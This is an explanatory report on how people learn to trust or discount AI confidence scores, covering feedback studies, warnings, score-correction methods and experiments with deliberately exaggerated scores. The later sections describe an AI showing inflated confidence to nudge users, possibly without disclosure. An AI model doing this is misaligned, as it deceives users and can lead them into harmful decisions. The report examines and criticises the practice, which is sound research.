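To test the idea, Pescetelli and Yeung asked 46 volunteers which of two briefly shown boxes contained more dots. Four virtual advisers took turns giving a spoken opinion, phrased with either "I'm sure" or "I think", and the volunteers could then revise their answers. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60%. In each pair, one was always right when she sounded sure, while the other's confidence was unrelated to her accuracy. Half the volunteers heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong.

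The other half got no feedback on individual answers, but the more accurate advisers still influenced them more (p = 0.01), as did the advisers whose confidence was informative (p = 0.005). Their explicit ratings of the advisers showed the same pattern but fell just short of significance. Pescetelli and Yeung call informative confidence "calibration", but in this report's terms it is discrimination. Every adviser sounded sure half of the time, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can notice when an adviser is consistently overconfident. The volunteers also heard each adviser 100 times and could compare her with three others, whereas a person using a single AI has no others to compare it with.

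Agreement misleads people when they and the AI make the same mistakes. If a photograph of Chicago looks like New York to both of them, their agreement makes the AI seem more accurate than it is. People still use agreement to judge AIs. In three randomized experiments, Lu and Yin (2021, *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*) found that people's reliance on a model depended on how often it agreed with them on tasks where they felt confident. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) adds that participants had no information about the model's accuracy, and that few other studies have examined reliance under such conditions.

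### Learning from feedback

People are much better at telling that the scores are wrong if they find out whether each answer was right, as participants did in *Learning to Trust*. Li and Steyvers ran 50 trials. In each one, a participant watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw the AI's pick for the most common colour and a confidence score rounded to the nearest 10%. Participants earned one cent for each correct judgement of the AI.

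Each colour had the same number of dots, so watching them didn't help. The only way to do better than chance was to learn what the AI's scores meant.

| AI's scores | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People with the overconfident AI judged 62% of its wrong answers to be right in the first ten trials, but only 19% in the last ten. In those last ten trials they also accepted 92% of its right answers, so they had not simply become more distrustful.

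Li and Steyvers classed 44% of participants who saw reversed scores as non-learners, compared with less than 15% in the other three conditions. Non-learners were those who were right on no more than 60% of the last 20 trials. The true share may be slightly higher, because someone who was only guessing would have had about a 13% chance of passing as a learner.

The overconfident AI's average score was about 19 points above its accuracy. By the same formula, detecting a gap that large would take fewer than 60 answers, compared with 165 in the city task, so the study's 50 trials may not be too few. The AI's right and wrong answers also had very different scores, so seeing a few wrong answers at 50% or 60% was enough to suggest which scores not to trust. Participants could learn this without realizing that the AI was overconfident. The study measured how well they used the scores, not whether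 they recognized the direction of the error.

### The log-odds model

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model of how people translate the displayed score into a belief. If c is the score and v is the probability that the person gives to the AI's being right, the model assumes that

$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v}=b+w\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The intercept b is the person's baseline trust. It raises or lowers their belief at every score, and it alone determines their belief at a score of 50%, where the log-odds are zero. The slope w is the person's sensitivity to differences between scores. Someone who takes the scores at face value has b = 0 and w = 1, someone who ignores them has w = 0, and someone who trusts the AI less when its score is higher has a negative w.

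After each trial, the person compares the belief with the outcome g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. Both parameters then move in proportion to the error g − v:

$$b\leftarrow b+\alpha_b\,(g-v), \qquad w\leftarrow w+\alpha_w\,(g-v)\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The learning rates α determine how far b and w move. Each person has separate rates for b and w, and for trials where the AI was right and trials where it was wrong. This is a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists developed to describe conditioning.

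For example, people with the overconfident AI started with b at about 0.62 and w at about 0.55, so they read a score of 60% as about a 70% chance that the AI was right. If the AI then gets such an answer wrong, the error is −0.70. The group's estimated learning rates for wrong answers are 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w, so baseline trust (b) falls to 0.30 and sensitivity (w) barely changes. The next time the person sees a score of 60%, they read it as a 63% chance.

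The fitted model predicts 75% of individual judgements. In the reversed condition, the non-learners' average fitted slope at the end was 0.01, compared with −2.15 for the learners. This suggests that the non-learners had stopped treating high scores as a good sign but never started treating them as a bad one.

Li and Steyvers also conclude that people learn most from the most informative errors, because the estimated learning rates differed between right and wrong answers. The evidence for this is weaker for sensitivity than for baseline trust. The overconfident AI's wrong answers had scores around 50%, where the log-odds are close to zero. The update rule multiplies the change in sensitivity (w) by those log-odds, so sensitivity hardly changes after such an answer, whatever the learning rate. This makes the low estimated rate of 0.05 hard to interpret.

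### The "standard" scores were not calibrated

The standard condition looks like a calibrated baseline, but it was calibrated only on average. Let x be the displayed score in log-odds. Li and Steyvers drew x from a bell curve centred on 1 for right answers and on −1 for wrong ones, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. Right and wrong answers were equally common, so by Bayes' rule the true log-odds that an answer was right are

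$$\frac{(x+1)^2-(x-1)^2}{2\times 0.5^2}=8x$$

If the scores were strictly calibrated, the result would be x. The true log-odds were eight times those displayed, so an answer shown at 60% was right about 96% of the time, and one shown at 40% only about 4%. The average score and the accuracy were both 50%, but the expected calibration error (ECE) was about 0.25.

So people in the standard condition also had a lot to learn, which helps explain why they improved almost as much as the others. It also means the experiment can't show how much worse people do with shifted scores than with calibrated ones.

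For the overconfident AI, the true log-odds were 8(x − 1), which in the model means b = −8 and w = 8. By the last trial, participants had reached a b of −1.9 and a w of about 2.8. Here is what those averages imply for several displayed scores:

| Score shown by the overconfident AI | Share of answers that were right | Belief at the start | Belief after 50 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | under 1% | 65% | 13% |
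| 70% | 26% | 75% | 62% |
| 80% | 95% | 80% | 88% |
| 90% | over 99% | 86% | 99% |

People had learned roughly where to stop trusting the AI. They thought it more likely right than wrong when its score was above about 66%, while the ideal cut-off was about 73%. Between those two scores, they tended to accept answers that were mostly wrong. Their belief that the AI was right also rose much more slowly with its score than its actual accuracy did. This matters little when people only have to judge an answer right or wrong, but it could matter more when they have to weigh the AI's answer against their own.

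### Why learning may be harder in practice

This AI was unusually easy to learn from because its right and wrong answers rarely had similar scores. If its AUC had been 0.778, the value for GPT-3.5, an ideal observer would have correctly judged only about 71% of its answers, instead of 97%. People would then have learned less about the scores from each outcome, and learning would probably have taken longer.

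Participants couldn't do the dot task themselves, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when people have their own answers. Knowing something about the task might help people spot the AI's errors, or it might lead them to blame the AI for their own mistakes. Li and Steyvers also point out that feedback in ordinary use is often late or missing, and that a single session can't show whether people remember what they learned.

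The shift was also the same on every trial, whereas a language model's scores may be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. A lawyer who has learned to discount a chatbot's confidence on difficult points of law may also discount it on easy ones, where the score was already too low.

### Confident advisers who turn out to be wrong

Research on human advisers also suggests that people respond to overconfidence mainly when they can see the errors. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) found that an error damaged a confident witness's credibility more than a hesitant one's. In an experiment described in *The Psychologist*, people first found the more confident of two witnesses to a car accident more credible, but preferred the less confident one after learning that both had made a mistake about something else that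 day. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) had people guess strangers' weights from photographs with an adviser's help. When people saw how accurate the advice was, they rated the credibility of advisers who were wrong at 2.2 if those advisers had been about 95% confident and 2.8 if they had been about 30% confident. When people got no feedback, they rated the confident advisers higher whether or not they were accurate, and moved 93% of the way towards their estimates, compared with 60% for the hesitant advisers.

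Those advisers were wrong five times in a row, which is much easier to notice than a 10-point gap between score and accuracy. And even with free feedback, the confident advisers did not have significantly less influence on people's estimates, although people rated them lower. People may say that they distrust an overconfident adviser and still follow the advice about as much.

In another version, participants could give up one lottery ticket to see how accurate the advice on the next photograph was. Sah and colleagues found that participants did this an average of 1.6 times out of five when the adviser was hesitant, but only 0.6 times when the adviser was confident. If people treat AI scores the same way, they will check an overconfident AI less often than an underconfident one and take longer to notice its errors.

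## Is it better to warn users or to correct the scores?

Correcting the scores looks better than warning users. In a second city experiment, Li and colleagues told some people that their AI was overconfident, but they still gained 4.5 points less accuracy from its advice than people with a calibrated AI (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 7.8). The shortfall was 5.6 points (2.2 to 8.9) with an underconfident AI.

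The researchers recruited 126 new people, again 42 for each AI. Before the ten practice photographs, everyone read that their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, with a definition and an example. They had to stay on that page for at least ten seconds and tick a box to confirm they understood. During practice, they learned after each photograph whether their final answer was right, and at the end they saw the AI's overall accuracy and their own. As in the first experiment, they received no feedback during the 30 main tasks.

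After practice, 31 of the 42 people with the overconfident AI (74%) described it correctly, as did 32 of the 42 with the underconfident one (76%). Without the warning, only 26% and 29% had done so. But the people who were warned had read the right answer a few minutes earlier, so the question mostly tested whether they had taken it in. About a quarter either hadn't taken it in or didn't believe it.

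Recognizing the problem hardly helped them. The last two rows of this table show the number of answers out of 1,260 decisions per group, reconstructed in the same way as for the first experiment.

| Measure | Overconfident AI, no warning | Overconfident AI, warning | Underconfident AI, no warning | Underconfident AI, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 69.6% | 46.1% | 40.5% | 44.9% |
| Over-reliance ("misuse") | 41.3% | 31.6% | 29.6% | 32.1% |
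| Under-reliance ("disuse") | 73.2% | 80.4% | 83.3% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy gain | 7.2 points | 8.0 points | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| Wrong answers corrected | 236 | 173 | 147 | 174 |
| Right answers abandoned | 145 | 72 | 65 | 86 |

With the overconfident AI, people who were warned abandoned 73 fewer right answers than people who weren't, but they also corrected 63 fewer wrong ones, a net improvement of 10 answers. They switched to the AI's answer too rarely, in 46% of disagreements, compared with 57% to 59% for users of the calibrated AI.

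People with the underconfident AI should have followed it more after the warning, but they did so only slightly, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The extra switches were bad almost as often as they were good.

The groups are too small to show that warnings do nothing. The true change in accuracy gain could be anywhere from −2.4 to +4.0 points for the overconfident AI and from −2.9 to +3.9 for the underconfident AI. In the first experiment, miscalibration had reduced the gain by 4.7 and 5.4 points, respectively, so the warning probably didn't recover the whole loss but may have recovered part of it.

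### Why people came to doubt the answers

Li and colleagues think that distrusting the scores led people to distrust the AI's predictions too. After the warning, people trusted the scores less, which was reasonable. But their trust in the predictions also fell, from 5.2 to 4.4 out of 7 for the overconfident AI and from 5.0 to 4.4 for the underconfident one, although both AIs were still right 70% of the time. The researchers suggest that people judge an AI as they would a colleague, so overconfidence looks like arrogance and underconfidence like a lack of skill.

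Most strikingly, people in the underconfident group read that their AI was more accurate than it claimed, yet ended up trusting its answers less than people who had read nothing. Disappointment may have played a part, since the statement's example described an AI that was right 90% of the time and people then learned that theirs was right 70% of the time. But disappointment can't be the whole explanation, because the overconfident group's example had an accuracy of 70%, the same as they went on to see, and their trust fell even further.

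The statistical support for this account is moderate. Trust in the scores and trust in the predictions were correlated (R = 0.65), but the same correlation would also appear if some people rated everything high and others rated everything low. Each one-point drop in trust in the predictions was associated with about 4.4 points more under-reliance. If that relationship is causal, the overconfident group's 0.8-point drop in trust explains about half of its 7-point rise in under-reliance.

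The wording of the warning could explain some of the rest. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that claimed 90% and was right 70% of the time, which is twice the real gap. Someone who took 20 points off an average score of 80% would put the AI at 60%, below the 65% that people get right alone, and would have good reason to reject its advice. The correct discount of 10 points leaves the AI at 70%. But the underconfident group's example also had a 20-point gap, and people who applied it would have put their AI at 80% and followed it much more often. That group didn't follow the AI much more often, so its behavior fits better with the explanation that the warning made people distrust the AI in general.

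Two features of the design make the effect of the warning uncertain. First, users received the statement and the feedback together, so it is unclear which changed their behaviour. Second, the researchers ran the two experiments separately, so they did not randomly assign people to get the warning or not. Before the second experiment started, its two miscalibrated-AI groups were slightly less favourable to AI than their counterparts in the first (3.3 out of 5, compared with 3.5 and 3.6). That could be chance, but it might account for some of the lower trust. The calibrated groups gained almost the same in both experiments (11.9 and 12.5 points), which makes a large difference between the samples unlikely. Comparing warned users with users of a calibrated AI avoids the problem of separate samples, because both groups were in the second experiment.

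Vaguer warnings may not affect trust. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) collected 378 ratings of advice shown under different AI disclaimers. Trust averaged 3.9 out of 5, and people found the advice credible in every disclaimer condition.

### Telling people how far off the scores are

People warned only that an AI is overconfident or underconfident still have to guess by how much. Accuracy figures for each confidence level, such as "answers shown at 90% are right 70% of the time", would let them correct each score themselves. The closest tests give people the AI's accuracy overall or for each type of answer, rather than for each confidence level.

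Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, asked 112 people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $100,000 a year. One group saw only the AI's prediction, and a second also saw its confidence score. A third group saw the prediction, the score and how often the AI was correct, which was 91% of the time when it predicted the lower income and 59% when it predicted the higher one. A fourth group saw all of this plus explanations. People who saw the score without the track record reported relying on the AI 9.8% more when it was confident. For those who also saw the track record, the score made virtually no difference to reported reliance. Their accuracy did not rise significantly after they saw the AI's advice, although they had started out more accurate than the first two groups and had less room to improve.

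The track record shown to participants may have misled them. The paper describes the two figures as recall, the share of actual low or high earners that the AI identifies, but the sentence on the screen was about how often each prediction is correct. Half of the people in the main tasks were high earners. If the AI identified 91% of the low earners and 59% of the high earners, its predictions of a lower income would be right about 69% of the time and its predictions of a higher income about 87%. The display gave the opposite impression, that predictions of a lower income were more reliable. Even a correctly calculated track record can mislead in this way if it comes from cases with a different mix of low and high earners.

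People also find it hard to use a single accuracy figure. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) reports that, in a deception detection task, stating the machine's accuracy raised trust in its predictions even when the stated accuracy was 50%. Explaining the figure as a frequency largely removed that effect. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants read that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, but they answered only 49.8% of questions correctly after seeing its answers. If the AI did as well on those questions as it had before, they would have done far better by copying it.

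Showing scores as frequencies also helped in a skin-cancer task, though the evidence is limited. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, asked 50 people without medical training to judge 15 photographs as benign or cancerous, with help from an AI that was right on 12. Each person saw no score, the original score, a corrected score, or the corrected score as a frequency. Only the people who saw frequencies switched to the AI's answer more often when its confidence was higher.

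However, the frequencies exaggerated the differences between scores. A calibrated score of 72% means that about 72 of 100 similar cases are benign. Participants instead read that the AI would call 72 of 100 similar cases benign and that 51 of those 72 would be benign, which applies the score twice. On this scale, 90% becomes 81 in 100 and 60% becomes 36 in 100. People may have responded to the wider spread as much as to the format. Each display also had only about a dozen users, and none significantly reduced over-reliance. People switched to wrong advice in 57% of cases with frequencies and 44% with no score, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

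### Correcting the score before anyone sees it

The other approach is to change the number on the screen. The simplest common method is temperature scaling, which divides all the AI's logits by one positive number, the temperature T, before applying the softmax function:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Temperature scaling can correct both overconfidence and underconfidence, because a temperature above 1 lowers the scores and a temperature below 1 raises them. With two options, a score of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, giving about 4.4 to 1, or 81%. The same temperature lowers a score of 75% to 63% and leaves a score of 50% unchanged.

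*SupportCal* (2026) points out that dividing every logit by the same positive number keeps the logits in the same order, so the AI's answer doesn't change. With two options, the scores of different questions also keep their order, so discrimination stays the same. With three or more options, the order of the questions can change. Suppose an AI gives the three cities 60%, 20% and 20% for one photograph and 58%, 41% and 1% for another. At a temperature of 2, its scores for the chosen cities become 46% and 51%, so it is now more confident about the second photograph than the first.

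A developer finds the temperature by trying different values on questions with known answers that are separate from the training data. The best value is the one that brings the scores closest to the accuracy. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), the best value for Google's Gemma 3 12B on two-option questions about latitude was 3.3, which turns a score of 99% into 80%.

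The method also works on percentages that a language model states in words, if the developer first converts them to log-odds. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) did this on a set of medical questions and arrived at a temperature of about 47.9. Scores that had ranged from 50% to 100% then fell between 50% and 62%. The ranking of the answers stayed the same, but a user who saw the new scores rounded to the nearest 10% would see only 50% or 60%, which is very little information for deciding which answers to rely on.

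A single temperature can also correct the average while leaving large errors at particular scores. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) applied a temperature of 16.5 to the scores of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in a puzzle task. The mean score (53.1%) then almost equalled the accuracy (53.4%), but the ECE was still 0.157.

Platt scaling is more flexible than temperature scaling because it multiplies the log-odds by one number and then adds another, which shifts them. The overconfident AI in the experiment by Li and Steyvers would have needed this shift, since its answers at 50% were almost never right and temperature scaling leaves a score of 50% unchanged. A multiplier of 8 and a shift of −8 would have corrected its scores exactly. Isotonic regression is more flexible still and can fit any curve that never falls as the original score rises.

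Flexible methods need more labelled data. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) had about 14,500 days of Australian weather set aside for validation. Isotonic regression, the more flexible of two methods they tried, cut the ECE of their rain forecasts from 0.089 to 0.008, while Platt scaling cut it only to 0.038. In Cao and colleagues' skin-cancer study, isotonic regression cut the ECE only from 0.11 to 0.10, while temperature scaling cut it to 0.05. But they measured these values on only 50 images and chose their method on the same images, so the ranking is not very reliable. Matrix scaling, the most flexible extension of Platt scaling to many categories, needs about a million parameters for 1,000 categories. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* says it typically overfits unless the validation set is large.

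All these corrections can fail when the data change. Suppose answers shown at 95% were right 81% of the time in the labelled data, but a hospital's new scanner lowers that to 65%. A temperature of 2 still changes the 95% score to 81%, which is now 16 points too high. If the original scores were too low, a correction can even make them worse, as Hekler and colleagues found with one recent classifier on badly degraded photographs.

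Some newer methods for language models try to reduce the need for labels, and others change the model itself. *SupportCal* calibrates post-trained models without labelled answers. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) builds calibration into training, using one objective to discourage overconfidence and another to preserve the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) compares four standard corrections with fine-tuning and with steering, which alters a model's internal activity as it answers. Changing the model may also change how often it is right, so a developer would have to retest both its answers and its scores.

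### Do users benefit from corrected scores?

Tests of real corrections have been less encouraging than the city experiments, in which the researchers wrote the scores themselves. Nizri and colleagues showed 150 people 20 rain forecasts each and asked how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. Another 175 people decided whether to approve loans. Correcting the scores did not change people's trust or how strongly their decisions correlated with the scores.

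That correlation is a poor test of calibration. It stays the same if every score moves by the same amount, or if all the scores are stretched or squeezed by a constant factor. People who followed both sets of scores exactly could therefore make quite different decisions and still produce almost the same correlation. (A version that deliberately pushed the corrected scores towards 0% and 100% did raise it.)

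The skin-cancer study has a different weakness. The AI made only three errors on the 15 photographs, and two of them had original scores of 94% and 82%. Rescaling that kept the scores in the same order could not have singled out those two answers as doubtful. Correction lowered the average score from 88% to 80%, which matched the AI's accuracy, but people still switched to wrong advice about as often as with the original scores.

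Correction may also need to account for the user's own confidence. A person often knows something the AI doesn't, so *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) argues that the AI's scores should be calibrated separately at each level of the person's confidence. To do this, a developer would have to collect people's confidence on labelled cases, which is considerably more work than fitting one temperature.

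### What users lose under each option

Take again the person who is right 65% of the time and an AI that is right on 85% of easy questions and 55% of hard ones. If this person follows the AI whenever they think it is more accurate than they are, the options have these results:

| Option | Team accuracy, scores 15 points too high | Team accuracy, scores 25 points too low |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the scores as they are | 70% | 65% |
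| Hide them, and the person follows every answer | 70% | 70% |
| Warn, and the person adjusts by 5 to 35 points in the right direction | 75% | 75% |
| Warn, and the person stops using the AI | 65% | 65% |
| Correct the scores | 75% | 75% |

A warning can work as well as a correction here, even if people only roughly guess the size of the error. A rough guess is enough because the AI is much better than the person on easy questions and clearly worse on hard ones. In the city task, where the AI's average accuracy was only 5 points above the person's, the guess had to be more accurate. Any warning could also lead people to give up on the AI altogether, and the second city experiment suggests that some move in that direction.

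Hiding the scores helps this person only if the scores are too low and the person knows that the AI is more accurate overall. Li and colleagues are reluctant to recommend it because it also removes any sign of which answers to doubt. In the salary task, people who saw scores were significantly more accurate than the AI, while those who saw only its predictions were not. Hiding scores makes the most sense when they are barely higher for right answers than for wrong ones, since users then lose little information.

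Correction is the best choice for developers who have suitable labelled cases, because users don't have to do anything. Someone who buys access to a chatbot usually can't rescale the scores it displays, but an organization can check the answers its own staff receive. By checking the roughly 165 answers needed to detect a 10-point gap, it could also measure the gap to within about 7 points either way. It could then tell staff how much to subtract from the displayed scores, which Li and colleagues' warning did not do.

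## Can an exaggerated score improve decisions?

Exaggerated scores can improve decisions under some conditions. People who give an AI's advice less weight than it deserves may use more of it if the scores are too high. When Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) deliberately raised an AI's scores in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, people's final answers became more accurate. Other researchers have proved that perfectly calibrated scores can keep even a sensible user from making the best decisions. Neither result shows that overconfident scores are better in general.

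In the experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues, each participant answered 32 questions with two options by moving a pointer along a scale. The two ends of the scale meant certainty in one answer or the other, and the middle meant "unsure". The AI's advice then appeared on the same scale, and the participant could move the pointer again. Participants earned more for being confident in right answers and less for being confident in wrong ones. The four tasks were identifying the period of a painting, identifying the city in a photograph, spotting sarcasm in Reddit comments, and judging a person's income from census data.

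The researchers created the "AI" advice by averaging the answers of earlier participants who had worked without help, not by training a model. The advice was about 80% accurate and less confident on harder questions. Its ECE was 0.074, which the researchers considered roughly calibrated. They told participants the overall accuracy but never revealed whether any particular answer was right.

In a first round, 246 people moved the pointer noticeably in response to this advice about half of the time, from 35% of the time in the sarcasm task to 56% in the city task. A move could mean switching answers or becoming more or less sure of the same one. Their final accuracy was 74% to 77%, so they would have done better by copying the AI.

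Vodrahalli and colleagues then trained two small neural networks to imitate these people, one to predict whether a person will move the pointer and the other to predict how far. Both use the person's first answer, the AI's advice and personal details such as age and opinion of AI. On people left out of the training, the first network had an AUC above 0.81 and the second explained 73% of the variation in the size of the moves. With these simulated users, the researchers could test different ways of changing the scores and keep the one that led to the best final answers.

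### The formula

Let A be the AI's original advice in log-odds, positive if it favours one answer and negative if it favours the other. The changed score is

$$g(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\operatorname{sign}(A)\,(\alpha|A|+\beta)}}$$

The formula multiplies the log-odds of the AI's chosen answer by α and adds β, without changing which answer the AI chooses. Platt scaling has the same form, but developers fit it to whether the AI's answers were right. Here the researchers fitted α and β to the simulated users' final answers, minimizing a logarithmic loss that penalizes a mistake more heavily the more confident the user is in it.

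With α = 1 and β = 0, the scores don't change. A larger α exaggerates high scores most, while β sets a minimum for every score:

| Original score | Shown with α = 1, β = 1 | Shown with α = 2, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (just over) | 73% | 50% |
| 60% | 80% | 69% |
| 70% | 86% | 84% |
| 80% | 92% | 94% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% |

The method could have lowered the scores with an α below 1, but it exaggerated them instead, with a β so large that even answers on which the AI was almost undecided appeared with clear confidence. *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), an article from the university's AI institute, Stanford HAI, gives the example of a score of 70% raised to 80%.

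### Results on the four tasks

For the main test, the researchers recruited 50 new American participants per task and randomly gave each person either the original or the exaggerated scores. They report that exaggeration increased people's accuracy and their confidence in the right answer on nearly all the tasks. Stanford HAI puts the accuracy gain at about 2 to 6 points, which suggests some improvement on every task.

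The gains were larger for paintings and cities, where the AI was more accurate. The table's last column estimates how often the AI was right when it disagreed with a person, based on the threshold model's formula for disagreements and people's first-round accuracy.

| Task | People before advice | People after advice | AI in the main test | Disagreements in which the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
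| Paintings | 63.7% | 75.5% | 90% | 84% |
| Cities | 70.7% | 77.1% | 87% | 73% |
| Census | 70.1% | 73.6% | 78% | 60% |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 76.1% | 78% | 57% |

If exaggeration persuaded people to switch in 100 more disagreements chosen at random, they would gain about 68 right answers on paintings but 14 on sarcasm. These estimates assume independent errors. An average of people's answers probably shares many of their mistakes, in which case the AI was right in an even larger share of the disagreements. In the simulations, exaggeration also helped more when the AI was more accurate, adding 3.1 points to final accuracy when the AI was 85% accurate, 1.9 points at 79% and 0.7 at 75%.

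This also helps reconcile the result with the city experiment by Li and colleagues, in which overconfident scores reduced the accuracy gain. Their AI was only about 5 points more accurate than people, while the AI that judged paintings was about 26 points more accurate.

Vodrahalli and colleagues repeated two of the tasks with 100 people in Britain. With exaggerated scores, final accuracy was 8.5 points higher on paintings and 1.7 points higher on cities. Across both countries, the improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.009). But two thirds of the roughly 300 participants did the painting or city task, so the combined result mostly reflects the tasks that suit exaggeration best. Exaggeration also affected behaviour unevenly, making people move the pointer 14.3 points more often in Britain but only 3.3 points more often in the United States.

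### Why exaggeration helped

If users discount the scores, exaggeration can cancel the discount. In the log-odds model that Li and Steyvers used, a person who sees a score with log-odds x believes b + wx, where b is baseline trust and w is sensitivity to the score. If the AI shows αx + β instead, the person believes

$$b+w(\alpha x+\beta)=(b+w\beta)+w\alpha x$$

This equals x, the true log-odds, when α = 1/w and β = −b/w. Someone with no baseline bias who gives scores half the weight they deserve would need α = 2. They would read an accurate score of 80% as 67%, and an exaggerated score of 94% as 80%.

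But the right amount of exaggeration depends on the person. In the earlier example, the person is right 65% of the time, and the AI is right on 85% of easy questions and 55% of hard ones. With α = 1 and β = 1, the AI would show 94% confidence on easy questions and 77% on hard ones.

| User | Team accuracy, true scores | Team accuracy, exaggerated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gives scores 0.285 of the weight they deserve | 65% | 75% |
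| Takes scores at face value | 75% | 70% |

Exaggerated scores lead the discounting user to follow the AI on easy questions, but they also lead the trusting user to follow it on hard ones. The discounting user's weight comes from the estimate by Kong and colleagues. With exaggeration, this user gains 10 points and the trusting user loses 5. Vodrahalli and colleagues applied one formula to everyone.

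Their paper also calculates the best score to show a simplified user who adopts the AI's answer only if its score exceeds their own confidence by more than 10 points. The best change is usually the smallest increase that puts the score past this margin. For AI scores between about 45% and 55%, it is best to leave the score unchanged, because persuading the user to follow such uncertain advice would do more harm than good. For a user who overvalues the AI, the best score can be lower than the accurate one.

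Some of the improvement may have come from correcting original scores that were too low, rather than from exaggeration. Averaging people's confidence tends to produce cautious scores. If two people with independent evidence are each 70% sure of the same answer, their combined evidence supports about 84%, but the average is still 70%. An ECE of 0.074 would allow scores to be up to about 7 points too low on average. The instructions may also have contributed. If the researchers again told people that the AI was about 80% accurate, they understated its accuracy on paintings by 10 points, and people had good reason to give it too little weight.

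Another experiment on paintings suggests that the exact scores mattered little. The researchers divided 100 people among four kinds of score, two of which gave every answer the same score. The "adjusted gain" is the average gain across groups of responses, grouped by people's first position on the scale, with each group weighted equally.

| Scores shown | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Adjusted gain |
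|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.0% | 79.2% | 19.0 points |
| Exaggerated by the formula | 69.9% | 82.7% | 28.5 points |
| Always 75% | 63.2% | 79.8% | 26.5 points |
| Always 97.5% | 70.3% | 81.5% | 29.1 points |

(The scale put these constant scores at 0.5 and 0.95, where 0 meant unsure and 1 meant certain.)

A constant score can't show people which answers to doubt, yet they did about as well with a constant 97.5% as with the formula. That makes sense for an AI that is right on 90% of the paintings, since knowing when to overrule it helps little. More surprisingly, people gained more from a constant 75% than from the original scores, even though 75% understated the AI's accuracy. Perhaps the main benefit came from removing the lowest scores, since Stanford HAI reports that people tended to ignore advice shown at 60% or 70%.

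The evidence from this experiment is weak because each version had only 23 to 28 users. Before the adjustment, the formula's advantage over the original scores was 2.6 points, which could easily be due to chance. The adjustment also gives rare first answers, such as very confident mistakes, as much influence as common ones.

### Is it acceptable to show a false number?

Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their AI "can mislead the user". They write that the methods are "not currently suitable for practical use" and were meant to show why developers should study how people respond to scores. Later in the paper, they argue that the approach could be used in practice if developers had an accurate model of user behaviour. They compare it to a nudge, a change in presentation that steers people towards a better choice, reasoning that people may not fully absorb what a confidence of 0.7 means.

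The comparison is too favorable to changed scores, because they give users false information and putting the healthier meal at the top of a menu does not. With β = 1, users see 73% confidence for an answer that is little better than a coin toss.

People also use confidence scores for decisions other than choosing between two answers. Suppose a doctor orders a second test whenever the AI has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. If the true score is 90%, the doctor should order the test, but with α = 1 and β = 1 the doctor sees 96% and skips it. An exaggerated score that improves the choice of diagnosis could therefore worsen the decision about what to do next.

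Telling users about the exaggeration would remove the deception, but it might also remove the benefit. In the second city experiment by Li and colleagues, people who had read that their AI was overconfident adopted its answers much less often. A developer who relies on exaggeration therefore has a reason not to disclose it.

Exaggerating the score could also stop working once users see the AI's mistakes. Participants in these experiments never learned which answers were right, but many people at work eventually do. In a betting game run by Dhuliawala and colleagues, people who saw a few confident errors bet less on later answers, even though the AI had returned to normal. Vodrahalli and colleagues assumed that a person's way of using advice stays the same, which they list as a limitation. They also tested no experts.

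Exaggeration raises the scores of wrong answers as well as right ones, so it will increase over-reliance even where it improves average accuracy. The simulated users responded most often to advice that was confident and wrong. In the Stanford HAI article, Zou concedes that an overconfident AI could lead people into mistakes, but argues that such errors are inevitable because a fallible person makes the final decision. Some errors are inevitable, but that doesn't justify the additional ones that exaggeration causes. A doctor who gave up a correct diagnosis might have kept it if the score had not been exaggerated, and the patient harmed by the change gains nothing from the improvement in other patients' care.

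The researchers suggest choosing a different loss function when mistakes have serious consequences. This could limit the harm from wrong advice, but the displayed confidence score would still be false.

### How calibrated scores can defeat a sensible user

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez describe a different problem that can arise even if people give the scores exactly the right weight. They consider yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has a disease, where both the AI and the person give the probability of "yes". A score of 0.4 therefore means that the AI is 60% confident the answer is "no".

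They assume that a sensible person never changes a "yes" to a "no" because the AI, the person or both have become more confident in "yes". This sounds like a minimal requirement, but it can rule out the best decisions. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of case:

| AI's confidence in "yes" | Person's confidence in "yes" | True chance of "yes" | Best answer | Best sensible rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
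| 0.6 | low | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| 0.6 | high | 0.3 | no | yes |
| 0.4 | low | 0 | no | no |
| 0.4 | high | 0.8 | yes | yes |

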